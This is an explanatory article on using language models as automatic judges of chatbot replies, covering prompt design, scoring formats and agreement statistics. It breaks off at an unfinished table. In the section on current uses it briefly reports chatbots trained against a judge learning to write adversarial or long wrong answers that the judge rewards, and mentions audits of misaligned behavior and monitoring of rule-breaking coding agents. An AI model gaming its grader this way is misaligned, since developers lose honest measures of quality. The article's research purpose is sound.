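# Reliability of large language models as automatic evaluators of chatbot responses

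## How a language model grades a chatbot's reply

Most chatbots, programs that converse in everyday language, now run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text a word or part of a word at a time. Developers need to know whether a chatbot's replies are good, but an open conversation has no set of correct answers to check them against. People can rate the replies, but that takes time and money, so many developers use a language model instead. They give it the conversation, the reply and a description of what a good reply looks like, and ask for a verdict. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and the grading model the judge. Sometimes the judge is the same model that wrote the reply.

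Before language models could grade replies, developers relied on measures that count shared words. The best known, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It treats one human-written reply as the correct one and counts the words and short runs of words that the chatbot's reply shares with it. Good replies to the same remark often differ from one another, whereas translations of the same sentence tend to be similar. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a speaker suggests going to see a movie. The human-written reply declines and asks to do something active, while the chatbot's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. The chatbot's reply is reasonable, but it gets a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no words with the human one.

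Liu and colleagues checked BLEU and several similar measures against human ratings. On Twitter conversations, the highest rank correlation was about 0.36, where 1 means the measure and the raters ranked the replies in the same order. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure had a correlation distinguishable from zero. When the raters were split at random into two groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95, so the low correlations were due to the measures rather than to disagreement among the raters.

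### One reply and its grade

In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade more than 120,000 replies from SODA, a large collection of dialogues written by an older model, GPT-3.5. In one dialogue, a woman called Yasmine tells her wife that she feels anxious about her job because she isn't sure she could find a new one that pays as much. When her wife asks why, Yasmine answers that she may lack the skills to find a job that pays as much as her current one, that her current job is secure but doesn't pay that well, and that in this economy she isn't sure she can find a job that pays as much as her current one.

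That last answer is the reply to grade. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of the conversation, so Yasmine stands in the chatbot's place. The prompt that GPT-4 received had, in outline, these parts:

1. a role: an expert evaluator of dialogues between two speakers;
2. the task: find every fault in the reply, and leave aside any faults in the earlier turns;
3. a list of fault types, among them coherence (the reply contradicts or ignores something said before), lack of common sense, and repetition;
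4. a request for an overall score from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), with a comment of at most 25 words;
5. an output format that a program can read, with an empty list if the reply has no faults;
6. two graded examples, one of a sound reply and one of a faulty reply;
7. the dialogue and the reply.

GPT-4 identified two faults. Under coherence, it wrote that Yasmine contradicts herself, since she first doubts that she can find a job that pays as much and then says her current job doesn't pay well. Under repetition, it noted that she keeps making the same point about pay. It gave an overall score of 2, with a short comment citing both faults.

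The coherence fault is debatable. Yasmine first describes her pay as hard to match and then as poor, which is jarring. But the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone on a low wage may well doubt that she could match even that. GPT-4's verdict is defensible, but a human rater could also defend a milder one.

Each of these verdicts cost a little under one US cent. Mendonça and colleagues estimate that a human annotator would have cost 30 cents per reply.

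The grade depends as much on the earlier turns as on the reply. Without Yasmine's first remark, there would be much less evidence of a coherence fault. Mendonça and colleagues graded only replies with at least one turn before them, because GPT-4 scored opening lines far too low, even when the prompt limited it to surface errors.

### Scoring one reply or comparing two

Mendonça and colleagues write the judge's task as a function:

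f(c, r) → s, with s between 1 and 5

Here c is the context (the conversation so far), r is the reply, and s is the score. In the example, c is Yasmine's first remark and her wife's question, r is Yasmine's answer, and f(c, r) = 2. In this method, called direct scoring, the judge gets one reply and gives it a score, usually with an explanation.

In pairwise comparison the judge gets two replies to the same context and names the better one, or declares a tie:

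g(c, r₁, r₂) → r₁, r₂ or tie

Suppose a second chatbot had Yasmine answer simply that her job pays well and she is afraid of losing the income. A judge comparing the two answers should pick the second. That choice would not show whether the second answer is good, because one bad answer can still be better than another.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made both forms standard. Others had already tried language models as graders, but nobody had tested the idea systematically. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, roleplay and math. Six models answered them, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged the answers in pairs. When both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. The often-repeated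 claim that model judges agree with people in over 80% of cases comes from this study, but the two figures fall to 66% and 63% when ties are counted. In June 2023 LMSYS, the group that ran the study, added the GPT-4 grade to its public ranking of chatbots. Its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists the grade beside a rating based on 42,000 user votes.

The choice between comparing replies in pairs and scoring them individually depends partly on how many judgments each requires. With n chatbots there are n(n−1)/2 pairs for every question, so the six models in MT-Bench require 15 comparisons or six scores per question. Scores can also be converted into comparisons afterwards by counting the reply with the higher score as the winner.

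Papers disagree about whether direct scoring or pairwise comparison is more precise. Zheng and colleagues warn that direct scoring may miss subtle differences between two replies, and that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. Mendonça and colleagues hold that direct scores are more precise, especially for chatbots of nearly equal quality. The two groups may mean different things by precision, since seeing two replies side by side makes a small difference easier to spot, while a score records how good each reply is. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) divides the work along these lines, with pairwise comparison for collecting the preferences used in training and direct scoring for tasks that need an absolute mark, such as feedback to students.

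The scoring scale also varies. Zheng and colleagues used 1 to 10, and a prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses 0 to 100. Researchers have focused mostly on wording the criteria and training the judge. According to *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), they have rarely tested the scale separately.

Some set-ups add a correct answer to the input. Zheng and colleagues did this for math problems, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for factual questions on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. It isn't possible for Yasmine's wife, who asked nothing that has one correct answer, but it is possible for a chatbot that answers questions from a fixed set of documents. In *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering*, Dang, Le and Nguyen (2026) give the judge a question, the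 expected answer and the chatbot's answer. The judge labels the chatbot's answer TRUE, FALSE or, if the chatbot declined to answer, NOT GIVEN. A low score wouldn't distinguish between the last two, which need different repairs. A false answer suggests a problem with the model that writes the replies, whereas a missing one may mean that the documents don't cover the question.

### What the prompt asks for

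A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, while a few-shot prompt also includes graded replies to show the judge what a 2 or a 5 looks like. GPT-4's prompt for the Yasmine dialogue was few-shot, with two examples. Zheng and colleagues tried three examples, one for each possible outcome of a comparison. GPT-4's verdicts became more consistent, but the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive, and they couldn't rule out that the examples introduced new biases. They kept the zero-shot prompt as their default.

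The order in which the judge gives its score and explanation also matters, because each word a language model writes depends on the words before it. A judge that lists a reply's faults first can base its score on them, whereas an explanation written after the score can only justify it. Mendonça and colleagues had GPT-4 explain before rating, after early trials in which this order gave better evaluations. MT-Bench's prompts also instruct the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict.

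Prompts differ in how much the judge must write before giving its verdict. The 0-to-100 prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* requires a single whole number with no explanation. One judge tested in *JudgeBench* (2024) is prompted to write its own answer to the user's question, then analyze both replies, and only then choose between them. Even when a judge explains its score in full, the two may not match. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the consistency between critique and verdict as a separate property of a judge.

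A prompt can ask for a level of confidence too. In the most elaborate version that Dang and colleagues tested, the judge sets itself up to K smaller questions about the chatbot's answer, and attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each step. The program multiplies them:

C = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, with m no larger than K

If C falls below a chosen threshold, the case goes to a person. Three steps at 0.9 give a C of about 0.73. The formula treats the steps as independent, and C falls as steps are added. Seven steps at 0.95 give a C of about 0.70, although no single step looks doubtful.

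The layout of the prompt can cause errors when a model grades longer conversations. Zheng and colleagues first split their two-turn conversations across two prompts, and GPT-4 had trouble locating the chatbot's earlier answer. Putting the whole conversation into one prompt and telling GPT-4 to focus on the second question largely fixed the problem.

### Which model does the judging

The simplest judge is an instruction-tuned model, one trained to follow written instructions of all kinds but not specifically to grade. GPT-4 is one, as are the much smaller models that Mendonça and colleagues tested as cheaper judges, such as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B, whose weights anyone can download. The prompt for the small models was shorter than GPT-4's. It included zero to five graded examples and called for a score and a brief comment, but it had no list of fault types and no instruction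 to look for faults first. The difference in prompts could account for part of any gap between the small models and GPT-4.

A fine-tuned judge is a language model trained further on graded replies. Mendonça and colleagues trained the same small models on about 86,000 of GPT-4's verdicts, each with a dialogue, a reply, a written assessment and a score. A model trained this way learns to grade as GPT-4 does, even where GPT-4 is wrong. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists several judges that other groups have built specifically for grading, including JudgeLM and Prometheus.

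More recent fine-tuned judges can be narrow. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) starts from Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and trains a separate add-on for each of six yes-or-no criteria. Every training example has a rationale followed by a verdict. The small model writes the rationale first, and if it leads to the wrong verdict, a rationale from a teacher model replaces it.

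Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer, which goes further than a prompt asking a model to explain first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gave the same kind of further training to judges built from Qwen3-8B with and without its reasoning mode, and found that the reasoning judges did better.

That study used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as its standard for "better". A strong model whose verdicts serve as the labels for other judges is called a reference judge. GPT-4 had this role in *SODA-EVAL*. Its score of 2 for Yasmine's answer counts as correct there, so a small model that gives a 4 is wrong by two points, even if many people would also have given a 4. The small instruction-tuned models' scores correlated only weakly with GPT-4's.

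### Where developers use judges now

Leaderboards and benchmarks still commonly use language models as judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes the Arena-Hard benchmark, in which a GPT-4 judge compared each chatbot's replies to 500 difficult user messages with those of a fixed baseline model. Researchers still reported results on a later version in 2026. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* gives a reason to be cautious about such results. A model trained against a reasoning judge did very well on that benchmark because it had learned to write adversarial replies, which the judge prefers even though they are no better.

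The second large use of a judge's verdicts is to train chatbots. In one common method, the chatbot writes several replies to the same message, the judge scores each, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If all the replies get the same score, the chatbot learns nothing from that message, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* counts how often a judge produces such ties. It also has a separate, stronger model grade the finished chatbot. Scoring can be cruder for factual questions. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reward of 1 when GPT-4o marks an answer as correct and 0 otherwise. It warns that a weaker judge may accept very long, wrong answers, which the chatbot would then learn to produce.

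Developers also use judges to help decide what to release. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 showed a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior on the company's automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions per model. One model investigates the target in simulated situations, writing the user's side of the conversation, and a separate judge scores the target on about 30 kinds of behavior. Smaller teams rerun a fixed set of test messages after each change to their product and use a judge to flag what got worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) endorses this use but recommends checking the scores against human labels before using them to make claims about quality.

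Low cost is much of the appeal of using a language model as a grader. The research institute RAND found that its best automatic grader for open-ended answers did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. Low cost also makes it possible to monitor systems already in use. Apollo Research (2026), which tested graders for monitoring coding agents, recommends single models that cost between 4 and 42 cents per grade. For chatbots that answer from a company's own documents, Dang and colleagues also automate the test questions. One model writes questions and expected answers from the documents, the chatbot responds, and people review only the low-confidence verdicts. Some judges work during the task, such as the one in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, which checks each step an agent takes before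 the next one goes ahead.

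## How agreement with a reference is measured

Before relying on a judge, developers can test it on replies that already have labels, a process called meta-evaluation. The labels, called the reference, may come from people, a stronger model or known correct answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, lists nine statistics that researchers commonly use to compare a judge with its reference. The same judge can score well on one statistic and poorly on another.

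### Yes-or-no verdicts

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 replies for faults. According to the reference, 250 of them are faulty. The judge flags 100 of these, along with 38 sound replies.

| | Judge flags the reply | Judge doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reply | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Sound reply | 38 | 712 | 750 |
| Total | 138 | 862 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the judge and the reference give the same verdict. Many papers call it accuracy or exact match. Here the two agree on 100 faulty replies and 712 sound ones, so raw agreement is 812 out of 1,000, or 81%.

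That sounds good, but a judge that never flags anything would agree with the reference on all 750 sound replies and score 75%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement of this kind:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the judge handed out the same number of flags at random. The judge flags 13.8% of the replies and the reference marks 25% as faulty, so by chance both would mark the same reply as faulty 0.138 × 0.25 = 3.45% of the time. Both would pass the same reply as sound 0.862 × 0.75 = 64.65% of the time. Together that makes a p_e of 0.681, and

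κ = (0.812 − 0.681) / (1 − 0.681) ≈ 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the judge that never flags anything, p_o and p_e are both 0.75, so kappa is 0.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction, but starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between raters on the same reply, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random. With yes-or-no labels, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0, so D_o in the example is 0.188. The judge and reference labels total 2,000, of which 388 (19.4%) are "faulty". Two labels drawn at random from that pool differ with probability 2 × 0.194 × 0.806 ≈ 0.313, so alpha is about 0.40.

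Alpha is nearly the same as kappa here, but it can be used in more cases. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, prefer it because it works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. It can also count a small difference between ratings on a scale as less disagreement than a large difference.

Neither kappa nor alpha distinguishes missed faults from false alarms. Three other statistics do:

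- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of faulty replies that the judge flags: 100 of 250, or 40%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 100 of 138, or about 72%.
- Specificity is the share of sound replies that the judge leaves alone: 712 of 750, or about 95%.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.52 here. Like kappa, it gives missed faults and false alarms equal weight.

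A developer who wants to know how many faults the evaluator misses needs recall, while someone who has to review every flagged reply will care more about precision.

| Question | Statistic | This judge | A judge that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do judge and reference agree? | Raw agreement | 81% | 75% |
| How far does their agreement exceed chance? | Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0 |
| The same, for any number of raters or a graded scale | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | −0.14 |
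| How many of the faults does the judge catch? | Recall | 40% | 0% |
| How many of its flags are right? | Precision | 72% | undefined |
| How many sound replies does it leave alone? | Specificity | 95% | 100% |
| How good are recall and precision together? | F1 | 0.52 | 0 |

Kappa and alpha treat the judge and the reference equally, so swapping the two leaves both statistics unchanged. The same swap exchanges the values of precision and recall, which therefore make sense as measures of the judge's skill only if the reference is right.

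### Scores on a scale

When a judge gives scores from 1 to 5, exact agreement is a crude measure, because a 4 against a 5 counts as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5. Researchers often report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where the x values are the judge's scores, the y values are the reference scores, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It measures how closely the judge's scores follow the reference scores along a straight line, from −1 to 1. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks. It measures whether the judge puts the replies in the same order as the reference, however large the steps between them.

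A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's scores and still be far too generous. Suppose people give four replies the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The formula subtracts each rater's average, so the extra point disappears, and both correlations are a perfect 1. Yet the judge and the people never give a reply the same score, and kappa is −0.23. A developer who releases any chatbot with an average of at least 3 would release this one based on the judge's average of 3.5, even though the people's average is only 2.5.

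Weighted kappa is a compromise between the two. It usually penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so one-point disagreements lower it only slightly, and the generous judge gets 0.71. Weighted kappa doesn't measure whether a judge scores too high or too low, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports each judge's offset, which is its average score minus the average reference score. In the example, the offset is +1.

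Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, measured how much the choice of measure matters. They had 54 models compare 1,994 answers with known correct answers, and three people scored each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores of 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those also passed a second test, based on kappa, which required a model to agree with the people about as well as the people agreed with one another. The human raters' average kappa was 0.80. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low. It might have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45, and so pass the first test but fail the second.

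Correlation can also be misleadingly low. If the judge's scores are the reference scores plus random errors, then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the reference scores and e is that of the errors. Suppose e is 1 point. With reference scores spread evenly from 1 to 5, s is 1.41 and the correlation is 0.82. If 90% of the replies deserve a 5 and the rest a 4, s is only 0.3 and the correlation falls to 0.29. (This ignores the fact that no score can go above 5.) The judge's errors are as large as before, but there are hardly any differences between the replies for it to pick up. A weak correlation on a set of mostly good replies is therefore poor evidence of a weak judge, and it isn't comparable with a correlation from a more varied set.

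### Raw agreement and kappa on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges from nine companies. The oldest judges date from spring 2024 and the newest from March 2026. The whole study produced about 541,000 judgments, many of them from repeating the same comparisons to test how stable the verdicts were. To measure agreement, each judge gave one verdict on every item in three benchmarks:

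- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had labeled as a win for reply A, a win for reply B or a tie;
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in which one reply is labeled as the better one;
- JudgeBench, with 350 items on which the label depends on which reply is objectively correct.

Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off or cut it to a minimum for most of the reasoning models, so the results may not hold for the same models with full reasoning.

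On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, although its raw agreement was 0.849. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. A common scale, which Han and colleagues also use, classes kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate". Norman and colleagues call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which kappa removes from raw agreement. They recommend using kappa or alpha as the headline figure.

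Chance agreement is too small to explain the whole gap between the raw agreement of 0.849 and the kappa of 0.511. Kappa would be about 0.77 if the three labels were equally common (p_e = 1/3), and about 0.70 with two equally common labels (p_e = 1/2). A kappa of 0.511 would require a p_e of about 0.69, and a single label would have to make up roughly 80% of the verdicts. But the paper describes the MT-Bench labels as balanced. It also states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when they actually lower it. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculate that two raters who both use one label 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, compared with 50% for two evenly split labels.

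A better explanation is that the two figures cover different items. The paper's definition of exact match leaves out every item that people labeled as a tie, but kappa appears to include ties. The definition of kappa has no such exclusion, the appendix lists all 2,391 MT-Bench items with A, B and tie as possible labels, and the paper describes the agreement figures as covering the full benchmark. If the three labels are about equally common, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to a raw agreement of about 67% on all items, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties counted. About half of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's two figures would then come from the ties and the other half from kappa's correction for chance. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report raw agreement with ties included.

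The other two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench, support this explanation. Their labels have no ties, so raw agreement and kappa should cover the same items. If the two labels are equally common, the gap between raw agreement and kappa should then equal the share of items on which judge and reference disagree. On RewardBench, the judges disagree with the labels on about 9% of items on average, and the average gap is 10 points. JudgeBench fits nearly as well, with 21% disagreement and a 24-point gap. On MT-Bench, the same reasoning predicts a gap of at most 17 points, but the average gap is 39 points.

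When two labels are evenly split, a raw agreement of 0.80 gives a kappa of 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a study with a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 to show what happens when one category dominates, but those figures can occur without a dominant category.

Leaving out ties raises a judge's measured agreement with people, partly because ties are most common in the hardest comparisons. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous chatbots, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were most frequent between chatbots of similar quality. Zheng and colleagues had already found that GPT-4's agreement with people, with ties left out, rose from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, found that its judge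 agreed with people on 72.4% of comparisons where people had picked a winner. With ties included as a third label, agreement was between 51% and 53%, and kappa was between 0.25 and 0.28.

How often the judge itself declares a tie also affects measured agreement. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how judges compare chatbot replies that contain advertising, eight judges declared ties at widely different rates. According to the paper, such differences change both raw agreement and kappa.

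Raw agreement on MT-Bench also depends on how researchers combine the human votes. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, kept only the 1,132 of 1,814 items on which all human raters agreed. They gave a judge half a point for calling a tie. GPT-4o scored about 86% when it compared replies directly, versus 83% in Norman and colleagues' study, though the prompts also differed.

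Haldar and Hockenmaier compared each rater with the majority of the human votes. They report an accuracy of 0.827 between people but an alpha of only 0.478, and attribute the difference to chance agreement. Ties may also have contributed, because 599 of their 761 items had only two human votes. When two people disagree there is no majority, and if one of their votes is used instead, that person automatically matches. Two people who agreed on 65% of items would then average about 83% accuracy.

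On RewardBench, kappa ranged from 0.616 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.898 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The standard way of loading the benchmark puts the better reply first in every pair, so the correct label is always A. A judge's raw agreement and its p_e then both equal the share of items on which it picks A, so kappa is 0 for any judge that makes a mistake, however good the judge is. Norman and colleagues avoided this by randomizing whether the better reply came first or second.

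The judges' rankings changed a good deal between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Claude Sonnet 4 was 13th on MT-Bench and 2nd on RewardBench. Of the 21 judges, 11 moved by at least four places, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Part of the change in judges' ranks on MT-Bench is probably noise. The 21 kappas there lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so judges with neighboring ranks are less than 0.01 apart on average, while the standard error of each kappa is roughly 0.014. Norman and colleagues also point out that the benchmarks measure different things, since MT-Bench records which reply people liked and JudgeBench which one is correct. The published ranks fit that explanation, as the Spearman correlation is 0.89 between the JudgeBench and RewardBench rankings but only about 0.50 between MT-Bench and either of them.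 MT-Bench is also the only one of the three where people could call a tie, so a judge's readiness to declare ties may also have affected its rank there.

### Rare faults and balanced accuracy

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it still depends on how common faults are. Suppose the judge from the first example checks another 1,000 replies, of which only 10 are faulty. It still catches 40% of the faults and wrongly flags about 5% of the sound replies, so it makes 4 correct flags and about 50 false ones. Raw agreement rises to 94%, while kappa drops from 0.41 to 0.11, precision from 72% to 7%, and F1 from 0.52 to 0.12, even though the judge is as good at telling faulty replies from sound ones as it was before.

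Statisticians call the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the prevalence paradox. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, for example, the kappa between Gemini-3-Flash and human annotators was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two other kinds of violation. The study attributes the negative values largely to how rare those violations were.

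When faults are rare, a kappa near zero can still accurately reflect a judge's performance. If 10 replies in 1,000 are faulty and the judge flags 10 others, it has missed every fault. Raw agreement is still 98%, but kappa is −0.01. Recall shows whether a judge is useless or faults are just rare, which kappa alone does not.

Some researchers use other corrections for chance. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because one label dominates its validation sets by design. It reports agreement among human annotators as raw agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, the last two of which don't drop sharply when one label is rare. For two labels, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, so it ranks judges exactly as raw agreement does. In the first example, the judge that never flags anything would get a PABAK of 0.50 and an AC1 of 0.68, so both are poor measures of whether a judge can find faults.

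Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for a different solution, which is to average recall and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

The judge in the example gets 0.67 whether 25% or 1% of the replies are faulty. A judge that flags everything or nothing gets 0.50. The score also stays the same whether the developer defines the task as finding faulty replies or finding sound ones, whereas F1 would rise from 0.52 to 0.88 if the example counted sound replies as the ones to find.

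Their main argument comes from what developers do with the verdicts, which is often to compare how frequently different chatbots misbehave. If a chatbot's true share of faulty replies is x, the share that the judge flags is

y = recall × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

For two chatbots whose true shares differ by Δx, the shares that the judge flags differ by

Δy = (recall + specificity − 1) × Δx

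The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing that equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the judge in the example it is 0.35. If one chatbot gives faulty replies 25% of the time and another 15%, the judge flags 13.8% and 10.3% of their replies, so a difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 3.5. A judge with higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the difference.

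Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice of metric with two real judges, tested on 1,000 replies of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A had a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and judge B had 0.57 and 0.92. Judge B scored higher on raw agreement (0.90 to 0.85) and on F1. Its kappa, calculated from the published counts, is also higher (0.42 to 0.38). Judge A scored higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

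They also ran 100,000 simulations in which a developer picks one of three judges to rank five chatbots. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1. Each judge's recall and false-alarm rate were drawn at random between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were far worse than any a developer would consider. Balanced accuracy's advantage could be different among good judges. The simulations didn't include kappa.

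Although judge A has the higher balanced accuracy, the two judges would be about equally good at detecting a small difference between chatbots with violation rates near 8%, given the same number of replies. Judge A flags about 20% of all replies and judge B about 12%, and a share near 20% varies more from one sample to the next than one near 12%. Dividing each judge's J by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B.

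Collot and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their formula holds only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors with every chatbot, which isn't true if it favors replies from related models. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of missed violations and false alarms, but a safety team may care much more about missed violations. The argument also covers only judges that grade one reply at a time. For pairwise comparison, they consider raw agreement suitable because the labels are naturally balanced, but this doesn't settle how to handle ties.

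Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly because it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge should be accurate against the truth. That objection is strongest where the truth is known, as with a math answer. For most chatbot replies, the reference is another opinion, so it may be more appropriate to treat both the judge and the reference as fallible raters. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) uses kappa to compare three judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The researchers chose kappa over F1 because they expected most verdicts to be negative and consider kappa robust to that imbalance. Collot and colleagues dispute that it is.

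The judges' overall kappas in that study ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but on individual criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion, they ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Some of that spread could come from how often each problem occurred rather than from how well the judges recognized it. Publishing the four counts for each criterion, as in the first table above, would let readers check this and calculate whichever statistic suits their purpose.

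## Which conversational errors take several steps of reasoning to detect

The judge in the worked example above caught 40% of the faults, but detection rates can differ greatly between kinds of fault. Some faults are visible in the reply itself, while others appear only when the judge compares the reply with the rest of the conversation or with everyday knowledge. Yasmine's answer had one of each. The repetition is visible in the answer, but the judge has to infer the coherence fault from her remarks about pay.

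### What a judge has to do to find an error

Typos, garbled text and stage directions are among the easier errors to detect because a judge can recognize them from the reply alone. A stage direction is narration that doesn't belong in a chat, such as a description of what the speaker is doing.

A contradiction usually depends on an earlier statement. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, give an example from SODA. Speaker A wants to move back to their home country. Speaker B asks what will happen to the two of them, and A replies that they can still visit each other and won't be in different countries. To find the fault, a judge has to:

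1. go back to A's first remark, about the home country;
2. work out that A now lives abroad, near B, so the move will put them in different countries;
3. compare this with A's assurance that it won't.

Speaker A later invites speaker B to visit, which makes it unlikely that B is moving too. The human annotators marked the dialogue as incoherent and gave it an overall score of 2. GPT-4 found no fault and gave it a 5.

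Recognizing a failure of common sense requires a premise that nobody in the conversation has stated. In one SODA dialogue, a speaker spoils a surprise party. To notice the mistake, a judge has to know that the guest of honor isn't supposed to hear about the party beforehand. In a longer example from *SODA-EVAL*, a customer wants a completely different haircut, and the stylist suggests starting with a shorter style because they can always go longer later. Nothing else in the conversation conflicts with this, so the judge has to know that hair takes months to grow back, infer that the stylist can't undo a short cut, and see that the stylist's reasoning is backwards. GPT-4 did so and gave the reply a 2.

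The premise also has to be common knowledge. In another SODA dialogue, a speaker asks for advice on patenting a catalytic converter they have invented. GPT-4 flagged this as an error because catalytic converters already exist. Although they do, Mendonça and colleagues count this as a false alarm because detecting the problem requires expert knowledge rather than common sense.

To detect an unsupported assumption, a judge has to identify what the reply takes for granted and then look for support in the earlier turns. For example, a reply may imply that two people are a couple when nobody has said they are. Because a single remark could support the assumption, the judge has to check the whole conversation before concluding that nothing does.

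Detecting a forgotten instruction can require just as long a search. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several instructions that a chatbot might forget, such as a user's request not to explain section 3 of a document again because they have already read it. Suppose the chatbot explains part of section 3 a few turns later. The explanation may be accurate and relevant to the latest question, so to find the fault, the judge has to remember the instruction, check that the user hasn't withdrawn it, and recognize that the new material comes from section 3.

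Repetition is easy to detect when a reply reuses the same words, but harder when a chatbot asks something the user has already answered. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) counts both as repetition. In its example, a user says they would like to get a dog or two someday, and the chatbot asks whether they would want a cat or a dog. The chatbot hasn't asked this before, so a judge has to realize that the user's last remark already answers it.

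### Two lists of errors

Researchers usually classify errors by what is wrong with the reply rather than by how a judge could find it. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduced a list of labels called ABC-Eval. For the study, 46 students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging about 30 turns per conversation. Trained annotators then marked whether each of 16 labels applied to each chatbot turn. Ten labels are for faults, and the other six are for neutral or good behavior, such as replying with empathy, using facts correctly or introducing a new topic.

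*SODA-EVAL* has nine categories of fault and a catch-all. Some of the categories come from what GPT-4 reported in trial runs. For instance, it kept flagging pronouns that didn't match a speaker's name, because SODA's creators had replaced many names at random without changing the pronouns. Giving such reports their own category made it possible to filter them out.

The table below sorts both lists by what a judge needs in order to find the fault.

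| What the judge needs | ABC-Eval faults | *SODA-EVAL* categories |
|---|---|---|
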